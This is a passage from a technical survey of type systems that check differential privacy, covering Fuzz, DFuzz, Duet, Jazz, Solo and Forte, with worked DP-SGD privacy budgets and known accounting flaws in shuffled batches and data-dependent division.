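The natural proof is by induction on the structure of the program. One assumes that the theorem holds for the parts of an expression and shows that it then holds for the whole. The simple cases are:

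- **Variables.** The result is the variable itself, so it moves by s. The rule requires r ≥ 1, so s ≤ r·s.
- **Sum pairs.** If the components have numbers r and t for a variable that moves by s, they move by at most r·s and t·s. The pair moves by at most (r + t)·s, and r + t is the number that the rule assigns.
- **Max pairs.** Both components stay within the same bound, so the larger of the two distances does as well.
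- **Scaling.** The distance and the bound both grow by the same factor.

Applying a function is harder. In one run, the program applies a function f to a value v, and in the other it applies f′ to v′. One can split the distance between the results into two parts:

distance(f(v), f′(v′)) ≤ distance(f(v), f(v′)) + distance(f(v′), f′(v′))

The last term is at most the distance between f and f′, which Fuzz defines as the largest gap between their results on the same input. To bound the term before it, we need to know that f has sensitivity 1. But the program may have created f while running, so f need not be part of the original expression, and the induction assumption doesn't cover it.

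Reed and Pierce solve this by proving a stronger statement, in which two functions count as close only if they turn close inputs into close outputs. This gives the missing fact about f. In a language with recursion, the definition could become circular, so they state each claim for a given number of computation steps.

Gaboardi and colleagues prove the theorem differently for their own extension of Fuzz. They show that if two versions of a program are a certain distance apart, they are still within that distance after each takes one step of computation. Applying this result to every step proves the theorem for the whole run. The one-step proof uses the fact that if an expression has sensitivity R in x, replacing x with two values a distance s apart adds at most R·s to the distance between the results.

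Both proofs assume that the primitives satisfy the bounds stated in their types and that arithmetic is exact. However, *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) uses similar types to bound rounding errors.

### Adding noise

Fuzz describes random results with a type ○τ of probability distributions over τ, so a noisy count has type ○ℝ. Reed and Pierce measured the distance between two distributions by the natural logarithm of the largest ratio of their probabilities, divided by a fixed ε. Leaving out the division, as Gaboardi and colleagues do, is simpler because the number in the type is then ε itself. With this convention, a program of type ![0.5] row set ⊸ ○ℝ is 0.5-differentially private under add-or-remove.

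The cost of Laplace noise follows from the formula for its distribution. With scale b and centre m, the probability density at z is

e^(−|z − m|/b) / (2b).

If the centre moves from m to m′, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(|m − m′|/b). The distance between the two distributions is therefore at most |m − m′|/b, so adding Laplace noise of scale b has sensitivity 1/b:

laplace_b : ![1/b] ℝ ⊸ ○ℝ

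The checker treats this primitive like any other function. If a query has sensitivity Δ, applying laplace_b multiplies Δ by 1/b, so the release has a privacy loss of ε = Δ/b. The total of the clamped ages has sensitivity 100, so releasing it with noise of scale 1,000 gives a privacy loss of 0.1. If the programmer chose a scale of 10 by mistake, the checker would derive a privacy loss of 10 and reject a program that declares 0.1.

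Two more rules govern how a program uses random results. The command "return e" produces a distribution that gives e with certainty, and "sample x = e; e′" draws x from the distribution e and continues with e′.

- If Γ ⊢ e : τ, then ∞·Γ ⊢ return e : ○τ.
- If Γ₁ ⊢ e : ○τ and Γ₂, x :[∞] τ ⊢ e′ : ○τ′, then Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ (sample x = e; e′) : ○τ′.

The infinity in the return rule stops a program from publishing private values without noise. For example, no finite ε bounds the privacy loss of a program that returns the exact number of patients, because the count it always returns for one database is impossible for a neighbouring database with a different number of patients.

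In the sampling rule, by contrast, the infinity lets the rest of the program use the sampled value x in any way, including branching on it, because x is already private. The rule encodes the post-processing property.

The sum Γ₁ + Γ₂ in the sampling rule is basic composition. The probability of drawing x and then y is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. Moving to a neighbouring database multiplies the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Summing over all values of x preserves the bound. This is the adaptive form of composition, because the second step may depend on x.

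A program for the average age of the patients uses all of these rules:

```
sample s = laplace_1000(total(rows));
sample n = laplace_10(size(rows));
return s / n
```

The noisy total has a privacy loss of 100/1,000 = 0.1, and the noisy count has a privacy loss of 1/10 = 0.1. The division uses only s and n, so it adds no privacy loss, and the whole program is 0.2-differentially private. In a hospital with 5,000 patients and an average age of 45, the noise would typically shift the answer by about 0.3 years. If the programmer wrote size(rows) instead of n in the last line, the result would look slightly better, but the checker would reject the program because the return rule gives rows the number ∞.

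For queries on separate groups of patients, the checker can derive a smaller bound than this addition gives, but only if the program shows that the groups are separate. Fuzz has a primitive called split that divides a set in two according to a test. It has sensitivity 1 and returns a sum pair, because a new patient goes into only one of the halves. If the program splits the patients into those over 40 and the rest, and releases a noisy count of each half with a privacy loss of 0.1, the total privacy loss is 0.1. A programmer could get the same two counts by filtering the database twice, but then the variable rows appears twice and the checker derives 0.2. The second program is just as private as the first, but its bound is looser because the checker doesn't test whether the two filters overlap.

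This distance between distributions describes ε-differential privacy without δ. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2018) extends Fuzz to also cover δ.

### DFuzz and bounds that contain variables

In Fuzz, the numbers in types have to be constants. This is a problem for the k-means clustering algorithm, where each iteration adds 3ε to the privacy loss. A version with two iterations has a privacy loss of 6ε in its type, and a version with ten iterations needs a different type and therefore a separate program. Reed and Pierce say they developed primitives for choosing the number of iterations while the program runs, but left them out of the paper for lack of space.

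Privacy loss is difficult to bound for a recursive function, one that calls itself. Suppose one function handles any number of iterations and has a fixed privacy loss bound c. It performs one iteration, with a loss of 3ε, and calls itself for the remaining iterations, which adds another c. The checker would have to verify that c + 3ε ≤ c, which for positive ε is true only if c is infinite.

DFuzz, the 2013 language of Gaboardi and colleagues, solves the problem by allowing variables and simple arithmetic in the bounds. It also has types that record the size of a value. The type N[i] contains only the whole number i, and L(τ)[k] contains lists of k values of type τ. With points in the plane as data, k-means then has a type that one can write, slightly simplified, as

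for all i and k: N[i] → L(ℝ ⊗ ℝ)[k] → ![3iε] Bag(ℝ ⊗ ℝ) ⊸ ○L(ℝ ⊗ ℝ)[k]

The function takes a public number of iterations i, a public list of k starting centres and a bag of private points (a bag is a set that can contain the same element more than once). It returns k new centres, with a privacy loss of 3iε. With ε = 0.01, the privacy loss is 0.15 for 5 iterations and 0.6 for 20. The checker verifies both cases before the program runs.

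The code for k-means distinguishes two cases. If the number of iterations is zero, it returns the starting centres. Otherwise it is n + 1 for some n, so the function calls itself for n iterations, samples the resulting centres and performs one more iteration. The checker examines each case separately:

- With zero iterations, the program doesn't use the private points. The declared cost is 3·0·ε = 0, which is enough.
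- With n + 1 iterations, the recursive call costs 3nε and the last iteration costs 3ε. The checker needs 3nε + 3ε ≤ 3(n + 1)ε, and the two sides are equal.

The recursive call now has a smaller cost than the function that makes it, which a constant c could not express.

To check that such an inequality holds for every n and ε, the checker can use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. Gaboardi and colleagues planned to use Z3, a widely used solver. The checker collects the facts that hold in each case, such as i = n + 1, and the solver looks for values that satisfy these facts but violate the inequality. If the solver proves that there are none, the inequality always holds. If the programmer had declared a privacy loss of 2iε for k-means, the inequality for n + 1 iterations would be 2nε + 3ε ≤ 2(n + 1)ε. The values n = 0 and ε = 1 violate it,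 since 3 is greater than 2, so the checker would reject the program.

Forte uses a solver in the same way to check the constant hi − lo in a clamped sum, where the limits are variables. In both systems, the programmer writes the bound and the solver does the algebra, but the solver cannot check whether a trusted primitive has the right type.

DFuzz can also verify programs that divide a fixed budget among their steps. One of the paper's examples is k-medians, which chooses sites for factories so that they are close to a private set of customers. It improves its choice over T rounds, and each round costs 2sε′, where s is the sensitivity of the function that measures the cost of a set of sites. The program sets

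ε′ = ε / ((T + 1)(2s + 1))

so that the total for all rounds stays below ε whatever T is. The solver has to confirm that

2sT · ε / ((T + 1)(2s + 1)) ≤ ε.

This is true because T < T + 1 and 2s < 2s + 1. A final step that picks the best set of sites uses another ε, so the program's type gives a privacy loss bound of 2ε. With T = 10 and s = 1, the rounds use about 0.61ε, for a total of about 1.61ε. Part of the budget goes unused because the formula adds 1 to each divisor to rule out division by zero.

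Bounds are harder to check when a type system allows more arithmetic in them. DFuzz's bounds add and multiply whole-number variables, and no algorithm can decide every inequality of this kind. A solver may therefore fail to find an answer, and a sound checker must then reject the program even if its bound is correct. The inequalities for k-means and k-medians are easy, which suggests that this is a modest problem for typical programs. Gaboardi and colleagues had only a prototype in 2013, and Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues returned to the problem of checking such types in *Type-checking Linear Dependent Types* (2014).

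DFuzz cannot express some useful bounds because its arithmetic is too simple. The paper describes a more accurate way to count records against a list of cutoff values, with a privacy loss that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. DFuzz's bounds cannot include logarithms, so its checker cannot verify this version. It can verify another version, which Fuzz could not express, where the privacy loss grows in proportion to the list's length. Logarithms could be added to DFuzz, but they would make the constraints harder to solve.

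A more basic limit concerns algorithms whose privacy doesn't follow from adding up the privacy losses of their parts. Gaboardi and colleagues give the example of a private algorithm for vertex cover, the problem of choosing points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. Its privacy proof compares the two runs on neighbouring networks in more detail than sensitivities can express. CertiPriv, which works inside the proof assistant Coq, supports such comparisons and can even prove that the Laplace mechanism is private, which Fuzz and DFuzz assume. But a CertiPriv programmer has to write most of the proof, whereas a DFuzz programmer writes only the program and its types.

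## Checking a noisy training run

Fuzz and DFuzz can verify private k-means because it uses Laplace noise, whose guarantee has no δ. Neural networks usually need Gaussian noise, whose guarantee always includes a δ. Fuzz's rule for multiplying a privacy loss by a sensitivity doesn't work when there is a δ, so a type checker for private training has to track sensitivity and privacy loss separately.

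### Why scaling fails with δ

Suppose a function M is ε-differentially private and a program passes it x + x. The argument has sensitivity 2, so Fuzz derives a privacy loss of 2ε. This is correct because a change of distance 2 is two changes of distance 1, and each multiplies a probability by at most e^ε.

Now suppose M has an (ε, δ) guarantee, and D′ lies one step from D and one step from D″. Applying the guarantee twice gives

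Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ
≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The ε doubles, but the δ more than doubles. Over k steps, this argument multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). With ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the multiplier is about 209,000 instead of 100, so a δ of 10⁻⁶ becomes about 0.2. Researchers call this weaker guarantee for larger changes group privacy.

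Fuzz needs a distance between distributions under which privacy is equivalent to bounded sensitivity. Near, Darais and colleagues (2019) explain in *Duet* that no such distance exists for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The 2018 extension of Fuzz by Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues avoids this problem with group privacy, which often gives looser bounds than necessary.

Setting the Gaussian noise directly from the sensitivity is tighter than using group privacy. For a query with sensitivity 10 and a target of ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the direct method requires a standard deviation of about 106, and the group privacy method about 115. The difference in this case is only 9%, although Near and colleagues write that group privacy requires "much more noise".

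The 2018 extension also has a drawback for programs with several inputs, because it computes one privacy loss for the whole program. If a program adds Gaussian noise to x and to y, with a privacy loss of (ε, δ) each, the extension reports (2ε, 2δ). Duet reports (ε, δ) for each input, which is an improvement if x and y describe different people. If the same people appear in both, their losses still add up.

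### Duet's two languages

Duet consists of two small languages that a programmer can combine in one program. The sensitivity language works like Fuzz and can multiply sensitivities. In the privacy language, each variable carries a pair (ε, δ). The checker can add these pairs but not multiply them by a sensitivity. A private function accepts only arguments with sensitivity at most 1, so the checker never needs to scale the function's privacy loss.

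Noise commands connect the two languages. The main one, slightly simplified, is

gauss[r, ε, δ] ⟨x⟩ { e }

Here e is an expression in the sensitivity language, x is the variable to protect, and r is the largest sensitivity the programmer allows. If e has sensitivity at most r in x, the command has a privacy loss of (ε, δ) for x. Any other variable in e gets an infinite privacy loss. When the program runs, the command evaluates e and adds the usual Gaussian noise for sensitivity r.

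For example, gauss[2, ε, δ] ⟨x⟩ { x + x } has a privacy loss of (ε, δ). The checker rejects the same command with r = 1 instead of 2. The rules for returning values and for successive commands resemble those in Fuzz.

### One training step, line by line

This sketch of one DP-SGD step has five lines. θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate (the size of each update), σ for the standard deviation of the noise, and B for a constant that the programmer chooses without looking at the data.

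```
1  g = gradient(θ, r) for each record r
2  c = clip(row, C) for each row of g
3  s = sum of the rows of c
4  z = s + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ
5  return θ − η · z / B
```

| Line | What the checker derives |
|---|---|
| 1. Gradients | Changing one record changes at most one row of g, by any amount |
| 2. Clipping | Still at most one row changes, and no row is longer than C |
| 3. Sum | The sum moves by at most C under add-or-remove and 2C under substitution |
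| 4. Noise | The sensitivity and σ determine the privacy loss |
| 5. Update | No further loss, because the line uses only z and public values |

Because line 1 has no usable sensitivity bound in ordinary units, Duet gives the gradients a special number type. The distance between two such numbers is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, however large the difference. The checker therefore only has to verify that each record affects its own row.

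Clipping then lets us measure the change in ordinary units. The bound doubles under substitution because the old and new rows may point in opposite directions.

Duet's published rule for this conversion appears to be wrong by a factor of 2. In Duet, the number of rows in a dataset is public and neighbouring datasets differ by the substitution of one row, so for C = 1 the clipped gradients should have sensitivity 2, but the rule gives 1. This is an inference from the 2019 rules, which the developers may since have corrected.

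Line 1 may use the weights θ without restriction if they are either initial weights chosen without the data or the output of earlier private steps. The checker would reject line 5 if it used the noiseless sum s instead of z.

### The training loop

Duet's loop command repeats a step a fixed, public number of times. Each iteration receives the weights from the previous one as an ordinary public value. With basic composition, k steps of (ε, δ) cost (kε, kδ). Duet can also use a rule called advanced composition, which gives

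(2ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)), kδ + δ′)

where the programmer chooses the extra δ′. The formula holds only if the total ε is below 1. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, it multiplies ε by about 96 for 100 steps and by 960 for 10,000 steps, so it helps mainly in long runs.

Repeated Gaussian noise has much tighter bounds if one measures the privacy loss differently. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, compares two distributions P and Q:

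D_α(P ‖ Q) = ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α] / (α − 1), with x drawn from Q.

Higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. Rényi differential privacy, which Sato formalised in the proof assistant Isabelle, limits this divergence between the outputs on neighbouring datasets at one chosen order. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) limits it at every order with a single number ρ:

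D_α ≤ α · ρ for all α > 1.

For Gaussian noise on a sum with sensitivity Δ, the divergence is α · Δ²/(2σ²), so ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). The ρ values of successive steps add up. At the end, one can convert the total to an ordinary guarantee, because each order α gives ε = αρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). Choosing the best α gives

ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

### A privacy budget for 100 steps

Consider a run that uses all records in every step, with C = 1, noise of standard deviation 20 on the sum, 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. Under add-or-remove, the calculation is:

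1. Clipping to length 1 gives the sum sensitivity Δ = 1.
2. One step costs ρ = 1²/(2 · 20²) = 0.00125.
3. The loop costs 100 · 0.00125 = 0.125.
4. Since ln(1/10⁻⁵) is about 11.51, ε = 0.125 + 2 · √(0.125 · 11.51) ≈ 2.52.

Under substitution, the sensitivity is 2. One step then contributes 2²/(2 · 20²) = 0.005, and the whole loop contributes 0.5. The conversion gives ε = 0.5 + 2 · √(0.5 · 11.51) ≈ 5.30.

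Basic composition gives a far larger number for the same program. It splits the δ of 10⁻⁵ into 10⁻⁷ per step. Under add-or-remove, the Gaussian formula gives

ε per step = √(2 ln(1.25/10⁻⁷)) / 20 ≈ 0.286,

and 100 steps add up to about 28.6. At ε = 2.52, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 12, apart from δ. At 28.6, the factor is more than two trillion, so the guarantee is useless. The noise and the trained model are the same in both cases.

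Even the zCDP figure is somewhat too high. An exact calculation for 100 Gaussian releases gives an ε of about 2.0 under add-or-remove and 4.4 under substitution. The factor of 2 in Duet's conversion rule matters here because, with the published rule, the checker would report 2.52 for this run under substitution, which is below the true value of about 4.4.

Duet can check the calculation in ρ and then convert the result to ε and δ. Supporting a new privacy measure requires changing the form of the privacy loss, the rule for adding losses and the types of the noise commands. A programmer can also combine measures in one program, for instance by choosing a setting with an ε-private method and then training with zCDP.

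The program may also prepare the data before the loop, for example by clipping each record's features. If it saves the prepared data in a new variable, the privacy language would normally track privacy for that variable instead of the original data. Duet's "box" type stores the new value's sensitivity to the original data, so the type checker can count the privacy loss from the noise command against the original data. The program then doesn't have to repeat the preparation in each iteration.

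### What Jazz adds

In Duet, a programmer can use the built-in loop but cannot write a new loop function with a suitable type. Such a type would have to multiply the privacy loss of one step by the number of steps, and Duet forbids multiplying privacy losses. *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* (Toro, Darais and colleagues, 2023) introduces Duet's successor, Jazz, which solves this problem.

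Jazz allows multiplication where it is safe. For example, running an (ε, δ)-private step n times has a total privacy loss of at most (nε, nδ). Fuzz's scaling rule instead multiplies the privacy loss when the inputs are further apart, which is unsafe when δ is above zero.

In Jazz, a function's type includes the privacy loss for any outside variables the function uses, and the program incurs this loss each time it calls the function. A loop's type can therefore specify that if one step has a privacy loss of (ε, δ) for the training data, n steps have a loss of (nε, nδ). Advanced composition and batch sampling also have types of this kind. In Duet, each new operation of this sort needs a new typing rule and, strictly speaking, a new soundness proof for the language.

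Toro and colleagues use Jazz to check two larger algorithms in milliseconds: MWEM, which answers many queries from a private approximation of the data, and gradient descent with an adaptive clipping limit. However, their soundness proof covers only discrete distributions, because continuous ones are hard to combine with functions that take other functions as arguments. The standard form of DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which is continuous, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

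### Sampling batches

Most training runs use a small batch in each step. This improves privacy because a record outside the batch cannot affect the step, provided that nobody can see which records the program drew. If a step costs (ε, δ) for its batch, and the batch contains b of m records chosen at random, Duet charges

(2(b/m) · ε, (b/m) · δ)

for the whole dataset. With 1% of the records in each batch, a step of (0.5, 10⁻⁶) costs (0.01, 10⁻⁸). Tighter bounds exist, and Near and colleagues chose this one for readability.

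zCDP can't take advantage of sampling. It needs a bound at every order α, and at high orders the rare cases where the record is in the batch dominate. Accounting for batches therefore usually relies on Rényi bounds at moderate orders.

The result also depends on how the program forms its batches. In Poisson sampling, each record joins each batch independently with probability q, so batch sizes vary and a record may appear in several batches or none. In shuffling, the program puts the data in random order, cuts it into equal batches and uses each record at most once per pass. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) write in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most DP-SGD implementations shuffle but report figures for Poisson sampling. Shuffling is faster on large datasets, and deep learning software handles equal batches more easily.

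How large is the difference? Consider one pass with 10,000 batches, C = 1, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For this comparison, neighbours have the same number of records, but in one of them a record's gradient is always zero. Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/10,000, the Rényi loss of one step at a whole-number order α is at most

ln( Σ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)) ) / (α − 1),

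where k runs from 0 to α and C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. At α = 4, this gives a loss of about 0.022 for the whole pass. Adding ln(10⁶)/3 to convert it gives ε ≤ 4.63.

Suppose the program shuffles instead, and every gradient is a single number. The protected record has gradient 1 in one dataset and 0 in the other, while all other records have gradient −1. A batch of b records then sums to −b, unless it contains the protected record, in which case it sums to −b + 2 or −b + 1. The attacker can therefore often tell which batch contains the protected record, whichever dataset was used.

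The event that at least one noisy sum exceeds −b + 3 has probability about 2.3% if the record has gradient 1 and 0.004% if it has gradient 0. If ε were 4.63, the Poisson figure, the first probability could be at most about 0.43%, so that figure is wrong for the shuffled program. The same calculation with a higher threshold shows that the true ε is at least about 11. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the same method gives an ε of at most 0.82 for Poisson sampling and at least 1.9 for shuffling.

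This dataset is contrived, but the reported ε is supposed to hold for it too. Ertan and van Dijk also cite earlier proofs by Chua and colleagues that shuffling has weaker guarantees than Poisson sampling.

Ertan and van Dijk prove that one shuffled pass with M updates needs noise of at least C/√(2 ln M) to avoid a substantial privacy loss. For 10,000 updates, this is about 0.23C. Below that level, someone trying to tell two neighbouring datasets apart could keep both the false alarm rate and the miss rate to about 27% or less. A similar limit, up to a constant factor, applies to Poisson sampling, so switching to it doesn't make very low noise safe.

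A type checker cannot detect the mismatch if it wrongly assumes that the data loader implements the sampling command. Duet has a suitable command for separate batches. Since each record appears in only one batch, the privacy bound for a whole pass is no worse than the bound for one step without the benefit of sampling. In the example with noise of 0.5, that gives ρ = 2 and ε ≈ 12.5, close to the lower bound of 11. Researchers have also proposed sampling methods that are nearly as easy to run as shuffling but have privacy bounds similar to those for Poisson sampling.

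### Choosing the learning rate

Developers often train several models with different learning rates and keep the best one. Each trial uses the data, and so does the comparison at the end. Duet's example program does this privately:

1. It trains one model for each of n learning rates, using only (ε/n, δ/n) per step.
2. It counts how many records each model classifies correctly.
3. It picks a learning rate with the exponential mechanism, which chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(ε·u/(2Δ)), where u is the option's score and Δ is the sensitivity of the scores.
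4. It trains the final model with the full (ε, δ) per step.

Changing one record can flip the prediction for that record, but it changes the count by at most 1. The checker can derive this without analysing how a model makes predictions. For k steps, Duet's total ε is

2ε · √(2k ln(n/δ)) + ε/n + 2ε · √(2k ln(1/δ)).

The first term is the privacy loss from the trials, the second is from choosing the learning rate, and the third is from training the final model. With ten learning rates, 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is about 2.1 times the privacy loss from the final training alone. However, the trial models get over ten times as much noise as the final one, so the best learning rate for them may not be the best for the final model.

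A program that simply returned the learning rate with the highest score would fail the check. But if a developer tries ten rates by hand and submits only the last version, the checker cannot count the other nine.

Duet can also choose how to scale the data before clipping. It tries candidate scales in order until clipping would leave at least 90% of the records unchanged. The Sparse Vector Technique keeps the privacy loss at a single ε however many candidates Duet tries. Duet treats this technique as a trusted primitive, and Toro and colleagues point out that several published versions of it were incorrect.

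### Duet's case studies

Near and colleagues checked nine programs:

| Program | What it does | Lines of code | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent | Adds noise to each gradient | 23 | 0.51 |
| Output perturbation | Adds noise only to the final model | 25 | 0.39 |
| Noisy Frank–Wolfe | Privately chooses one direction for each update | 31 | 0.59 |
| Minibatching | Draws a random batch in each step | 26 | 0.51 |
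| Parallel minibatching | Uses separate batches | 42 | 0.65 |
| Gradient clipping | Limits each record's gradient | 21 | 0.40 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Chooses the learning rate | 125 | 3.87 |
| Adaptive clipping | Chooses how to scale the data | 68 | 1.01 |
| Z-score normalisation | Centres and rescales each feature | 104 | 1.51 |

All nine checks together take less than 10 milliseconds, and a single command in the code repository, uvm-plaid's *duet*, repeats them. The team wrote its own solver because the bounds contain logarithms and square roots, which standard constraint solvers handle poorly. The solver cannot settle every inequality, but it was enough for these programs.

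For noisy gradient descent, Duet derives the same bound as an earlier manual proof. For Frank–Wolfe, it improves on the published bound because the program uses zCDP instead of advanced composition. These results suggest that automatic checking need not increase the reported privacy loss, as long as the language includes the right accounting rules.

The team also measured the accuracy of models trained with noisy gradient descent and Frank–Wolfe. It used four datasets with between 10,000 and 70,000 records and at most 114 features. It trained on 80% of each dataset and averaged the test error over five runs. Both algorithms could produce accurate models at reasonable values of ε. At the same ε and δ, the newer privacy measures gave significantly better accuracy than advanced composition because they allowed less noise. This supports using the newer measures, but a programmer could do that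 without a type checker. The tests didn't include deep neural networks.

### Dividing by the number of records

Line 5 of the training step divides the noisy sum by a constant. Many implementations instead divide by a number that depends on the data, such as the batch size or its expected value, N · q, where N is the number of records. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that the usual privacy proofs don't cover this step. The proofs treat the division as post-processing, but post-processing must not use the data again. Under add-or-remove, N differs between neighbouring datasets, so dividing by it can reveal information.

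The leak comes from the scale of the noise. Dividing by N + 1 instead of N reduces the noise by a fraction of about 1/N. An attacker gets d samples of noise per step from a model with d weights, enough to estimate the noise's standard deviation with a relative error of about 1/√(2d). The reduction in noise is therefore about √(2d)/N times the error of the estimate.

In the 100-step example, one record's gradient can shift the noisy sum by 0.05 standard deviations per step. With N = 10,000 records and d = 125,000 weights, √(2d)/N is also 0.05, so the noise scale reveals about as much as the gradient. By this rough calculation, the exact ε rises from about 2.0 to nearly 3, above the 2.52 from zCDP accounting. The leakage increases with model size and decreases with dataset size.

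Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about model size through a more careful analysis of single training steps. In one of their examples, an attacker tries to detect whether a record was in the data and misses it half the time. The usual guarantee implies that the attacker's false alarm rate is above 40%, but the corrected analysis puts it below 20%.

They also audited the training steps of four published methods, DP-SUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage, by running them repeatedly on neighbouring datasets. The last three use Meta's Opacus library. All four leaked more than the usual guarantee allows. The audits used small datasets because the tests take too much computation on large ones with realistic models. The results show that the guarantee can fail, but not that a typical large training run leaks much through this route.

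According to Wang and colleagues, Opacus 0.13.0 divides by the actual batch size, versions 0.14.0 to 1.4 divide by the expected size, and version 1.5 rounds the expected size down to a whole number. An earlier bug report, Opacus issue 571, suggested that the usual guarantee remains nearly correct for large datasets when the library rounds this way, but Wang and colleagues disagree.

A simple example supports their view. With q = 0.01, rounding removes the leak for most neighbouring datasets by giving them the same divisor. But the divisor is 255 with 25,599 records and 256 with 25,600. That one extra record changes the noise scale by about 0.4%, 100 times as much as without rounding, and a privacy guarantee has to cover this case too.

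How serious the objection is depends largely on which datasets count as neighbours. Under substitution, N is the same for both datasets, so dividing by it reveals nothing, but the sum then has sensitivity 2C and the example's ε is 5.30 instead of 2.52. A library could justify 2.52 with the convention from the shuffling example, where a record's gradient becomes zero and N stays the same. It would need to state clearly that it uses this convention and that the number of records is public.

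Going by the typing rules, not a reported test, a type checker would catch the problem only if it treated the number of rows, N, as private. Duet treats N as public, so it would accept division by N. A checker that treats N as private, as Fuzz does for sets, would reject line 5 under the return rule if that line used N. Moving the division before the noise wouldn't help, because dividing one private number by another has no finite sensitivity under Duet's rules for arithmetic.

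The division would have to be in the code that the checker examines, though, and in practice it may happen inside the library's optimiser. The easiest solution is to divide by a constant chosen without using the data. The constant only changes the size of each update, so the programmer can adjust the learning rate to compensate.

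## Checking code written in Haskell, Rust and Python

Duet and Jazz are separate languages, so a team has to rewrite its private code to use them. Four other tools are libraries for languages that many programmers already know: Solo for Haskell, Forte and OpenDP for Rust, and DDuo for Python. Solo and Forte check a program before it runs. DDuo tracks sensitivity during the run, and OpenDP calculates it when the program builds a query. DDuo takes the least work for a team with existing Python code, but the team may not find out about a mistake until hours into a run.

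### Solo's list of data sources

Counting how often a program uses each variable, as Fuzz does, requires linear types. Abuah and colleagues explain that Rust and recent versions of Haskell have some linear typing features, but not enough to enforce differential privacy. Solo, their Haskell library, avoids linear types by attaching sensitivities to values instead of variables.

The programmer first names the data sources to protect, for instance one per input file. The type of each private value includes a list with one sensitivity per source. A number from the file ages.csv starts with the list {ages.csv: 1}. Adding the number to itself gives {ages.csv: 2}, and adding a number from incomes.csv to the result gives {ages.csv: 2, incomes.csv: 1}. Haskell's own compiler can do this arithmetic because it supports calculations inside types. It can often work out the lists, so the programmer doesn't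 have to write them.

Functions keep their ordinary Haskell types. A doubling function accepts a number with any list s and returns a number with the list s + s, so one definition works for every set of sources.

The type also records how to measure distance. For a list with one number per person, Solo can use the distance that Duet uses for gradients, which ignores the size of a change. Solo's sum function accepts only entries measured in ordinary units. The clip function forces each entry to between 0 and 1 and converts the list to those units. Summing this list without clipping it is therefore a type error. After clipping, the sum has sensitivity 1.

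To add Laplace noise, the programmer supplies a private value and an ε. The compiler finds the largest sensitivity in the value's list, so the programmer can't enter a wrong one, like the 1 claimed instead of 82 in the earlier example. The noisy result is an ordinary Haskell number.

Functions that take other functions as arguments need more care. Suppose a program applies a function to each of the 1,000 entries in a list, and the function ignores the entry and returns another private number, x. The new list contains 1,000 copies of x, so changing x by 1 changes the list by 1,000. Solo rejects this program because its map function, which applies a function to every entry, accepts only functions that work for inputs with any sensitivities and multiply those sensitivities by a fixed factor. The function in this example always returns a result with the sensitivities of x, whatever the sensitivities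 of its input.

Solo treats map as a trusted primitive. Fuzz can check the code of functions like map, but Solo cannot, because programs that use the library cannot access the inside of a private list. Abuah and colleagues used Solo to verify practical algorithms in four case studies and report that this restriction is not typically a barrier. Solo also requires that, when a program branches on a public value and both branches return private values, those values have equal sensitivities, whereas Fuzz can use one bound large enough for both.

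Solo handles ℓ₂ distances and both (ε, δ)- and Rényi differential privacy, so it can check programs with Gaussian noise. Its soundness proof covers only part of the type system and, like Jazz's, only discrete distributions.

### Forte and variables that change

In Haskell, a value never changes once created, so its list of sensitivities stays correct, but Rust programs often overwrite variables. For example, a function that adds to a running total can take a mutable borrow of the total, which gives it temporary permission to change its caller's variable. After the call, the sensitivity the checker recorded for the total may be too low.

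Abuah designed Forte for this style of code. A function's type in Forte gives the sensitivity of a borrowed variable before and after the call. For a function that clamps a dataset, sums it and adds the result to a total, the type amounts to this:

```
add_clamped_sum(total, data, lo, hi)
    before the call:  total has sensitivity s
    after the call:   total has sensitivity s + (hi − lo)
```

The checker examines the body of the function once and then uses the function's type at every call. Like Solo, Forte records one sensitivity per data source, although the current library fixes the number of sources at three. If a program adds up clamped sums from three hospitals, each with values between 0 and 100, the total's sensitivities start at (0, 0, 0) and become (100, 0, 0), (100, 100, 0) and finally (100, 100, 100) as each hospital's sum is added.

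Loops are harder to check because the check has to cover any number of iterations. Suppose the program adds one daily sum from the same hospital for n days. The checker needs a statement that holds before the loop and after each iteration, such as "after i days, the total has sensitivity 100i". Forte relies on Flux, an existing checker for Rust, which infers this statement automatically and derives a sensitivity of 100n for the final total.

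A program can also change one position of an array, as long as the position doesn't depend on private data. One of Abuah's examples adds n daily totals to seven slots, one for each day of the week. Two runs on neighbouring datasets write to the same slot, so each addition increases the difference between their arrays by at most the difference between the two totals added. But in a histogram, a person's data determines which slot changes, so Forte provides the histogram as a trusted primitive.

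### Why two borrows of one variable would break the theorem

Forte's soundness theorem depends on Rust's rule that no other part of the program can access a variable while a function has a mutable borrow of it. The function double_into shows why. It borrows two variables, p and q, adds q to p and leaves q unchanged. If p has sensitivity α and q has sensitivity β, then after the call p has sensitivity α + β and q still has β.

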